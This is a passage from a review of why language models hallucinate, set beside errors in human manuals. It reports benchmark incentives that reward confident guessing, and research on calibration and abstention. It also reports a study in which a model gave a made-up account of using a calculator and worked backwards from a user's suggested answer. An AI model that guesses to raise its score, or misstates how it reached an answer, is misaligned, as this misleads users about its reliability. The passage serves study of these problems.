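The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the chance that the next observation will concern something not seen before. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, and the estimate of it is the share of observations whose subject appears exactly once. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two villagers' once each. If we cover one mention at random, the person it concerns is missing from the other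 nine only if that person appears once, which is true of two mentions in ten. An eleventh mention would relate to the first ten much as the covered mention relates to the other nine, so the chance that it concerns somebody new is roughly 20%.

The true dates of unseen people can't have influenced training, so the proof can treat them as if they were drawn afterwards. Any model will then misclassify, on average, half of the test items about these people. The factor of two cancels that half, so the error rate is at least about as large as the missing mass. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

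The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people (in the example, half of the people appear once). The model can memorise the two villagers' dates, so its errors don't have to involve them. The errors fall on people who are absent from its training data, and the villagers only help to estimate how common such people are.

"At least 20%" is also a rounded figure. The theorem subtracts 2/|E|, δ and a term for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million.

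Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate not much above the bound. Their procedure memorises every date it has seen. For an unseen person, it abstains at the rate expected in documents about that person and otherwise picks a date at random, which is the simplest form of fabrication. More examples of "I don't know" in the training text would change how often the model answers, but it would still invent dates for some unseen people.

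Kalai and Vempala had published a version of the theory without prompts or abstention in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns tested its predictions in simulations and report in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. They also deliberately worsened calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, which fits the role of δ in the theorem.

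Rarity doesn't explain every error. Models have often invented citations, even though published books and articles usually appear in many places, including author pages and reference lists. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. The preprint has a clearer example of a poor model. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, partly because it processes the word in fragments such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

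The name of a software parameter is also less random than a birthday. Programmers follow conventions, so a model that has never seen the invented library has a better than random chance of guessing `deadline`. But `max_wait` fits the same conventions, so they don't determine which name is correct. For an obscure library, the theory predicts that the model will get the form right and the arbitrary part wrong, which is roughly what happened.

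The theorem leaves out inherited error because it assumes the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues mention "garbage in, garbage out" as an additional cause and expect real error rates to be higher because of it.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about unseen birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Guessing 3,650 unknown birthdays earns about ten points but produces about 3,640 falsehoods.

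"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential tests, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give that response less credit than an answer containing hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the tests can favour guessing even if nobody trains models on them directly.

The proposed penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer removes this incentive, because answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, which the *Nature* version gives correctly, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. Giving 75% credit for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive and may be easier to explain.

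Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models from 2025, using a simple method for reducing hallucination in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. On SimpleQA, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty stated in the prompt, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores too. It also scored higher with no penalty stated, but that comparison is less informative because the researchers then replaced abstention with choosing the better of two answers.

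The argument shows that guessing can raise a model's score, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination the grading causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but do not separate them experimentally. Students guess in exams because of the same incentive, and some exams, such as the older American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn the value of admitting doubt from life outside school, where making up someone's birthday, for example, soon leads to embarrassment.

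### Can abstention prevent hallucination?

Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable. They describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Their theorem implies that this program has a large δ, but a large δ is not a defect in a finished product. A model that abstains whenever its confidence is below 75% no longer matches its training text, yet its stated confidence can still be accurate. On this view, only base models have to hallucinate, because pretraining pushes δ towards zero. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues add that abstaining may be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with a little Māori has to assess each question separately.

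Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the theory of Kalai and Vempala and define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Within that theory, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone can't prevent this. The program with the database avoids hallucination because it doesn't innovate, so it is also not much use for anything new.

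Their result depends on the strong assumption that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for much of programming, where someone who has read that `deadline` takes a number of seconds can infer that `connect(deadline=45)` works, even if nobody has ever written that line.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) raises a harder problem for abstention. Guo and Li allow the model to abstain and assume that it has seen every fact it will need, with no errors. Its only limitation is memory. It has to tell facts from a far larger number of plausible non-facts, and it loses points for misplaced confidence. Guo and Li prove that the best strategy is to give high confidence to all the facts and the same high confidence to a small fraction of the non-facts, rather than to forget some facts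 or be slightly unsure of everything.

The reason is that ruling out non-facts takes memory. In Guo and Li's theory, a program that accepts every fact and a fraction *ε* of the non-facts needs about log₂(1/*ε*) bits of memory per fact. Accepting 1% of the non-facts takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and each tenfold reduction in that fraction takes about 3.3 more bits per fact. They found the predicted pattern in small models they trained on random strings and in larger models they adjusted to recognise book identification numbers.

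The model can't tell those non-facts from facts, whatever its incentives, so a confidence threshold can't remove them without also removing some facts. Abstaining therefore means giving up more correct answers than the database example suggests, though this doesn't refute the claim that a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining. The argument covers only facts without a pattern, and Guo and Li agree that looking facts up avoids the problem. People also have limited memories, and they write manuals partly for that reason.

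*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the incentive account more completely. It argues that a transformer, the usual design for language models, has no internal representation of what it does and doesn't know. On this account, the model must always continue the text, so rewarding abstention can't teach it when to abstain. The paper proposes an external program that checks each claim against a structured body of facts and blocks the answer if any fails.

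This is less persuasive as a rebuttal, because "I don't know" is also a continuation of the text, and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave such answers to half of the SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that abstention is then just another learned pattern. But a learned pattern is enough for a reader if it appears mostly when the model would have been wrong, and experiments can test whether it does. They also describe the OpenAI theory as being only about incentives, although half of the preprint derives hallucination from pretraining.

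Their claim that a model needs something besides ordinary text is better supported. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof by Karbasi and colleagues that no automatic detector can learn to spot hallucinations from correct examples alone. Detection becomes possible once experts also supply labelled mistakes, and post-training can provide roughly that kind of information.

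Other proofs of inevitability are broader but less informative. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) explains, Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a true function, and prove that no computable model can match every such function on all inputs. Even "I don't know" would count as a mismatch. The proof doesn't establish how often mismatches occur on questions people actually ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that the probability of hallucination can be made very small, given some information about how long inputs tend to be. It also proves that without this information, for any training method and any amount of data, there is some possible world in which the model hallucinates at least half of the time. The paper doesn't consider this a practical problem, since input lengths are easy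 to measure.

### A simple model of ageing text

Kalai and colleagues' theory does not explain the error in the version 1 manual, which was correct until the developers renamed `timeout`. A toy model can illustrate this kind of error, but its numbers are not measurements.

Suppose a fact in a document changes at a constant average rate of *r* times a year, and any change makes the text false. If we divide *n* years into many short intervals, the probability that the fact stays the same through each interval is slightly below one, and multiplying these probabilities gives exp(−*rn*) for the whole period. The chance that the text is outdated after *n* years is therefore 1 − exp(−*rn*). At *r* = 0.2, or one change every five years on average, this chance is 18% after one year and 63% after five.

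If someone checks and corrects the text every year, *n* returns to zero each time. The chance of finding the text outdated then rises from 0 to 18% over each year, and averages 1 − (1 − exp(−*r*))/*r*, or about 9%. Checking every three months, as in the example of Google's freshness dates, would lower the average to about 2.5%.

| Average rate of change | Outdated after one year | Outdated after five years | Average with yearly review |
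|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years (*r* = 0.05) | 5% | 22% | 2% |
| Once in 5 years (*r* = 0.2) | 18% | 63% | 9% |
| Once a year (*r* = 1) | 63% | 99% | 37% |

These figures are for a single fact. A page with ten independent facts, each with *r* = 0.2, has an 86% chance of containing at least one outdated statement after a year. Real changes are not independent, because a new version of a library may change many parameters at once, which may then stay the same for years. Reviewers also miss things. The model doesn't cover original human errors such as `deadline=30000`, which are there from the first day and don't become more likely with age. Archive studies give actual rates of outdated text.

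### Rarity and age

The two theories predict that fabrications are most likely where the training text contains little information, and outdated statements where the world changes quickly and nobody has checked the text for a long time.

| Fact | Model without search | Old document that was correct when written |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthday | Almost always right | Right |
| A villager's birthday, printed in one obituary | May be invented | Right |
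| A popular library's parameter, later renamed | Right until the rename | Right until the rename |
| An obscure library's parameter, later renamed | May be invented from the start | Right until the rename |

A model with a fixed training date can make both kinds of error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists both rare facts and "temporal decay" among the data problems that cause hallucination. Its figure for decay is more than 50% staleness after six months, which would require *r* to be about 1.4. That value may be right for some fast-moving subjects, but it can't be right for text in general.

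The toy model can combine both sources of error. Suppose that a language model is wrong about 20% of a group of facts on its training date, and that each fact changes at a rate of *r* = 0.2 per year. The share it still gets right after *n* years is 0.8 × exp(−0.2*n*), so it is wrong about 35% of them after one year and 46% after two. A manual that began without errors would be wrong about 18% and then 33%. The calculation favors the language model by assuming that its knowledge was current on its training date. After a rename, years of old pages may still outnumber the new ones, so the same repetition that helps keep a model from inventing Einstein's birthday can make it more likely to repeat the old name, `timeout`.

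The remedies differ accordingly. More copies of a true statement in the training data make a fabrication less likely, but extra copies of an outdated page don't correct it. An annual review keeps a manual current, whereas a model needs new training or a search tool, and the pages that the tool finds may also be outdated. Readers can often see when a manual was last revised. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple counts of the training data can predict hallucination rates if the model is well calibrated, but readers of a commercial chatbot rarely have access to those data.

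The birthday theorem holds for any procedure, human or machine, that learns from a sample and then produces statements in the same proportions as its source. An engineer who had to name a timeout parameter for every library in existence, from memory and as often as real manuals do, would invent names for the same statistical reason. Manual writers seldom have to do this, because they usually choose a subject they know, can look up what they have forgotten, and can leave a line out.

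## Laboratory tests of what each source knows about its own errors

A manual writer who wants to recheck only the wrong lines needs some sign of which lines those are. Psychologists have tested people for such a sign for decades, and researchers can now look for one inside a language model. Even a reliable sign helps readers only if it changes the text they see.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

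Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked small versions of Google's Gemma 2 model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a program called a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into thousands of components, or features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of content. One feature was active almost only for known names, and another almost only for unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated the first and "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

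Ferrando and colleagues also turned these features up artificially. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the smallest model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. With the known-name feature turned up, it invented facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in larger models. The researchers had found the features in the model before post-training, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to the words "I don't know".

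Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because the name was unfamiliar. When the researchers activated the features that suppress refusal, it named a sport, seemingly at random.

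This mechanism may explain some fabrications. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused instead. These features tracked whether the name was familiar, not whether the model could recall a paper. A programmer's question about an obscure option in a popular library similarly combines a familiar name with a detail the model may not recall. The researchers caution that they had to intervene strongly to get these effects and that they have found only part of the mechanism.

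People confuse familiarity with knowledge too. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise unusual arithmetic problems and decide, in under a second, whether to recall each answer or work it out. When the numbers from a practised problem reappeared with a different operation, people often chose to recall an answer they had never learned.

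### Disagreement between repeated answers

Users of a commercial chatbot can't see its internal features, but they can ask it the same question several times. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, measures how much the answers disagree. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a version in which a program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and adds up the probabilities in each group. The entropy is −Σ *P* ln *P*, where *P* is a group's share of the total. If ten equally weighted answers all name `deadline`, the entropy is zero. If five name `max_wait`, three `wait_limit` and two `timeout`, it is about 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing.

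*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method detects only a subset of hallucinations. It can miss inherited errors such as `timeout`, which a model may repeat every time.

Some fabrications are just as stable. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled ten more answers to each question that post-trained models had answered wrongly with at least 95% confidence. In 68% of cases, the models kept giving the same false answer.

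Researchers usually report discrimination as a share of the available points, known as AUROC. In the earlier example, source A would get 0.5, which is chance, and source B would get 1. Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 in models before post-training and 0.51, close to chance, afterwards. The drop may be smaller across all questions, because they describe the repeated sampling only for the near-certain errors, which are the hardest for this method to catch.

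### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can be wrong because it never learned a fact or because it fails to produce one it did learn. Psychologists similarly distinguish mistakes from slips. An engineer who thinks `deadline` counts milliseconds makes a mistake, while one who knows it counts seconds but types 30000 out of habit makes a slip.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for the model's version of a slip. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly every time they sampled it, put them inside a longer prompt, and collected the ones it now got wrong. In 10% to 40% of these errors, depending on the model and the measure, the model's certainty was above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On one set of trivia questions, the confident errors that Mistral-7B made under two different prompts overlapped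 by 28%, compared with 5% for errors picked at random, so they weren't just noise.

One of the two prompts is a poor test because a model that answers wrongly may be imitating a weak student quite well. The prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob. Alice is smarter, Bob needs only half marks to pass, and guessing is better than leaving a blank. Bob then answers the questions. The other prompt is a child's request for help with a school project. It contains no weak student to imitate, and it also produced confident errors.

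A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), gives better evidence that the two kinds of error differ. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues adjusted models' internal activity to push them towards correct answers. This reduced errors by up to 22% where the model had earlier shown that it could answer, but by less than 8% where it had not. Adjusting the activity can only help a model produce facts it has already stored.

A model can also err in deciding whether to answer at all. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the score a model gives to its most likely way of starting an answer with the score it gives to its most likely way of starting an "I don't know". The difference, called the margin, correctly predicted in 98% of cases whether the model would answer or abstain. Across ten models and three sets of questions, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions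 with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. The team traced the margin to about 5% of each model's components. Those in earlier layers mostly raised it, and those in later layers lowered it, often by too little.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far in calling this a failure of control and not of knowledge. At an AUROC of 0.81 the signal is often wrong, so for some of the 27% the model probably had no good sign that it couldn't answer. Their stronger evidence is that a small program using the individual components made the right decision 12 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did. The model therefore had some useful information that it did not use.

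### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training connects the unknown-name signal to refusals, but it often makes a model's probabilities less informative. Huang and colleagues compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times more common. Right answers at that confidence also became more common, so a fairer measure is the share of these confident answers that were right. Based on their counts, this share fell from about 96–97% in every model to 74–90%.

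The chat format was partly responsible for the increase in near-certain errors after post-training. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the original models, these errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the originals. They conclude that the changed parameters explain most of the increase, but their counts don't support this for two of the three models. In a Llama model, near-certain errors rose from 18 to 637 with the chat format but only to 108 without it, so most of the increase depended on the format.

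The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the method. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct mathematical answers raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to more than 0.98 and worsened its calibration, even as its accuracy improved. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that a further round of training on the model's own correct answers restored good calibration, with an average AUROC of 0.88. Developers can therefore reduce this type of overconfidence if they measure it.

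Users mostly see a model's words, not its probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier findings that the automatic raters used in post-training often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, which fits DeVilling's complaint about human raters. A post-trained model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its internal probabilities, but it also tends to be too high. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

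### How often models abstain in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when they should. It has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, which models answer without search tools. The instructions are to answer only when confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

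In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two versions' scores are not comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong and answer the other 9% only partly or not at all. It therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, despite the instructions.

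The scoring rule helps explain this. It deducts one point for a wrong answer, which by Kalai's formula is the right penalty for a confidence threshold of 50%, so a model maximises its score by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belongs to two versions of Gemini 4, which shows that frequent abstention is possible in a leading family of models. The next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. A low rate does not measure how much a model knows, because a small model can get one by declining most questions.

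In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) instead chose questions that models mostly should not be able to answer. A quarter of the 3,000 questions are about invented people, places or works, and another quarter are about events after the model's training. The rest ask about obscure facts or about a value blacked out in a supplied document. The researchers fixed the questions and the rules for labelling answers before testing 14 models in August 2026. The overall score, which combines restraint, avoiding false statements and calibration, ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

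| Model | Abstained or hedged | Calibration when it answered (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 0.86 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 0.63 |

Abstaining often and being well calibrated are evidently different skills. GPT-5.4-mini rarely abstained, but its stated confidence was the second-best guide to whether its answer was right.

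The figures are rough, partly because the program that labelled the answers agreed only moderately with people who labelled a sample of 560, and on average understated how often models held back by about 14 percentage points. Şenol and colleagues also turned off extended reasoning and recalculated the calibration scores under a new definition, which raised Claude 5 Sonnet's score by 0.145. The four Claude models still took the top four places when the human labels were used for the sample.

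Models did best with the blacked-out documents. In a matched comparison, they abstained or hedged in 97% of cases when the value was missing and answered correctly in 99% when Şenol and colleagues restored it. Current models are apparently much better at detecting when a page lacks an answer than when their training didn't supply one.

A stated confidence figure can also be hard to interpret. Şenol and colleagues instructed models to report zero confidence when they gave no answer. Some models instead reported 95% or more, and the figure probably referred to the decision to abstain.

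### How well people judge what they know

People also give wrong answers with near certainty. For *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time, but they were right only 73% of the time. At odds of 1,000,000 to 1 or more, they were right 90% of the time. People were confident enough in such judgements to bet money on them.

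The 73% is close to the lowest figures for near-certain answers in Huang's post-trained models. This shows that people, like models, can be highly confident in false statements. Because the questions were different, the figures can't establish that the two are equally overconfident.

Some of the human overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger. Average confidence was about 71%, and about 72% of the answers were correct. On general knowledge questions that researchers had picked, the same people were about 14 percentage points too confident. Experimenters tend to pick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. The questions in AA-Omniscience were also chosen for difficulty, after being tested on leading models, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary questions either.

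Practice with quick feedback helps people judge how likely they are to be right. American weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and their probabilities of rain closely match the actual frequencies. People who write software manuals get much less feedback. A writer who mistakenly puts `deadline=30000` in an example, where the unit is seconds, may never hear from a reader whose program waited eight hours as a result.

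People seem to find it especially hard to judge how well they understand how things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this problem the "illusion of explanatory depth" in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). In their first experiment, 16 graduate students at Yale rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, including devices such as zippers and flush toilets. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of a few of them and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a question that tested whether they understood the mechanism. In later experiments, the drop was smaller for facts such as capital cities and disappeared for procedures such as baking cookies.

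This is fairly good news for manuals, which consist largely of procedures. A writer's confidence in "pass `deadline` in seconds" is probably a better guide to accuracy than their confidence in a paragraph on why connections fail. The students also noticed the gap by writing out their explanations, so documenting a function may correct some of the author's overconfidence before anyone reads the page.

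### Invented reasons

Readers who doubt a claim may ask the source for its reasons, which helps only if the reasons given are the real ones. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs, from left to right, were preferred by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the shoppers, so position clearly affected their choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in such cases report a plausible reason, much as an outside observer would.

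In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. In some trials they used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% if later suspicions count. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none.

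Both experiments concern quick, low-stakes preferences. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on thoughts they are attending to, especially if they report them while working. An engineer who has just traced a bug can probably say how she found it, but her explanation of why she named a parameter `deadline` three years ago deserves less trust.

Models produce made-up explanations in a similar way. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, its response described using a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no trace of a calculation inside the model, only what looked like a guess. When the user suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from it and presented the steps as a normal calculation. The researchers' method does not reveal everything a model computes.

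Models may have some access to their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asking whether the model noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes noticed and correctly named the concept, but the ability was highly unreliable. A model's account of its reasons, like a person's, is therefore not good evidence by itself. Models are easier to test, however, because researchers can rerun them as often as they like with the suspected cause removed.

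### Why manuals sound certain

An engineer's note such as "I think this is in seconds, need to check" might become "Set `deadline` to the number of seconds to wait" in the manual. Editors drop the doubt because readers want instructions, and a page full of "probably" would be hard to follow. This is right if the engineer did check, but it removes the only warning if nobody did.

A similar process happens more slowly in science. *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's study of a biology laboratory, describes how a claim starts as a scientist's conjecture, with qualifications attached. If other scientists accept it, the qualifications and eventually the scientist's name disappear, until a textbook states it as a plain fact. The textbook's confident tone reflects years in which people could have objected.

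Language models can remove the same qualifications in seconds, without any such process. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools up to 300 documents on the proposed American ban of TikTok and asked them questions a reporter might ask. Of 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The tools seldom invented names or numbers. More often they turned a senator's opinion into a statement of fact, or asserted without evidence who a document was written for. The sample is small, one person labelled it, and newer tools may do better.

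The paper itself also contains a human slip. One passage reports 10 responses from ChatGPT and 15 from Gemini, but the results reverse those totals. Both statements sound equally sure, and a reader can find the slip only by comparing them.

Tone is therefore a poor guide to which statements are correct in both sources, but a confident tone may once have been justified. An author with better self-knowledge would still have put `timeout` in the version 1 manual, because it was correct at the time. The page simply stayed the same after the later rename. Likewise, if a model trained before the rename has high internal confidence in `timeout`, that confidence fairly reflects what it learned.

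The model may well have had a weak or divided preference for the name `max_wait`, and a product could show this to the reader as a warning or an "I don't know". An engineer's doubts about `deadline` could also have reached the reader, but once the page is published without them, the reader can't recover them from the text.

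## Archive studies of errors in human documents

A published manual may not show an engineer's doubts about `deadline`, but most software projects keep every earlier version of their code and documents. Researchers can compare the code with the documents to find the day a page became wrong. Question-and-answer sites and scientific reference lists provide similar records, which include some claims that were never true.

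### References to code that no longer exists

Tan and colleagues found the old setting name in the glog instructions with a program that compares documents with code. The program reads a project's wiki and its README file, the page that introduces the project, and extracts anything that looks like a name from the code. It then counts exact matches for each name in the current code and in the code as it was when somebody last edited the page. If the count has fallen from at least one to zero and the page still contains the name, the program flags the reference as outdated. For `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE`, the count fell from one to zero.

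In 2022 they ran the program on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and on Google's projects there. The percentages cover the 918 popular projects and 1,879 Google projects whose documents mentioned something in the code.

| | Popular projects | Google's projects |
|---|---|---|
| References that were outdated | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Documents with an outdated reference | 19.2% | 9.7% |
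| Projects with an outdated reference | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| Average time outdated so far | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |

More than a quarter of the popular projects had a problem, but most of the names in their documents were in the code. Tan and colleagues suspect that Google's projects did better because they are smaller. The counts support this, since the popular projects averaged about 220 references each and Google's about 26, so Google's had far fewer references that could be wrong.

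The 4.7-year figure covers only references that were still outdated on the day of the scan. It leaves out those that developers had already corrected, so it is not the typical life of an outdated reference. Of 800 popular projects, 82.3% had an outdated reference at some point in their history. Developers eventually resolved about three-quarters of these references, and nearly half of those within a month. Some of the quick resolutions happened only because developers had deleted many files and then restored them.

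The program can flag documentation that is still correct. In one Google project, it flagged `text_out` because the name had disappeared from the code, but the feature still worked. Of the 15 Google projects that Tan and colleagues contacted, four accepted the reports, four called them false alarms and seven did not reply. The program can also miss outdated names, because any edit to a page resets the comparison. If somebody corrects a typo after a rename but leaves the old name in place, the scan of current documents no longer flags it. The scan would also miss `timeout` if another function in the project still used that word.

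Tan, Wagner and Treude (*Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, 2023) turned the program into a tool that warns developers before they accept a change. They note that it can't detect a wrong description of code that still exists, such as `deadline=30000`. It finds only names that were once right, so its results can't show how much documentation was wrong from the start.

### Answers that were obsolete when posted

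On Stack Overflow, programmers answer one another's questions and comment on the answers. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched the comments for "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" and "out of date". They excluded threads in which the question or an answer used the same word, because those threads might be about old software. This left 52,177 answers.

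In 58.4% of cases, the comment pointing out that an answer was obsolete appeared within 24 hours of the answer. Software rarely changes that fast, so most of these answers were probably obsolete when they were posted. For example, one user recommended a component called SoapFormatter, and three minutes later another replied that it was obsolete and recommended BinaryFormatter, which Microsoft has since retired too.

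People, like models, sometimes write things that are already false. The version 1 manual was correct when it was written and became outdated later, but an answer that presents a method as current after a newer version has replaced it is wrong from the start. Its author had probably learned something correct years earlier and missed the change. A model that learned `timeout` before the rename goes wrong in much the same way. A date on the page doesn't help readers here, and may even mislead them, because an answer from last week looks current.

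The 58.4% may be too high. Zhang and colleagues checked 669 of the answers by hand and found that 167 were not obsolete. In one case, the commenter had only predicted that PHP might change. Even if all these false alarms came on the first day, about 45% of the truly obsolete answers would still have drawn a comment that day. A bigger problem is that people mostly read and comment on new answers. If an answer goes out of date after six years, there may be nobody around to point it out. The share that were obsolete from the start is therefore probably lower among all obsolete answers than among those that somebody noticed.

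An obsolete answer isn't always false. In a second sample, made up only of actually obsolete answers, 63.8% still worked for people with older software.

Users updated only 20.5% of the answers in that sample and posted a new answer in 6.3% of cases, after an average of 118 days. Whatever they understood, most authors did not correct their answers. Across the whole collection, the answer's author pointed out the problem in only 24.3% of cases. Comments gave a solution for 44.8% of the problems, so readers who check them are better off.

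In one check that did not depend on comments, Zhang and colleagues found 10,793 answers that mentioned an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Users had updated 611 of these answers, or 5.7%.

### Dead links and forgotten READMEs

A link can stop working without anybody editing the document that contains it. In *9.6 Million Links in Source Code Comments*, Hata, Treude and colleagues (2019) collected links from 25,925 projects and tried all 382,650 distinct addresses. Of these, 9.1% returned the error "404 Not Found". Zhang and colleagues found that 11.9% of the links in Stack Overflow answers no longer worked.

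In samples that Hata and colleagues examined by hand, 37% of links to obscure sites, which appeared only once in the collection, were dead, compared with 7% of links to commonly cited sites. Language models also do worst on obscure subjects, but the difference in dead links is probably just because small websites close. Developers had revised only about 8% of the sampled links. They did seem to care, though, because the projects accepted all nine corrections the researchers submitted.

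Some of the dead addresses had never worked, because programmers had mistyped them or made them up as examples. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, to separate old links from invented ones. An archived copy proves that a page once existed, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that the page never did, since the archive doesn't hold everything.

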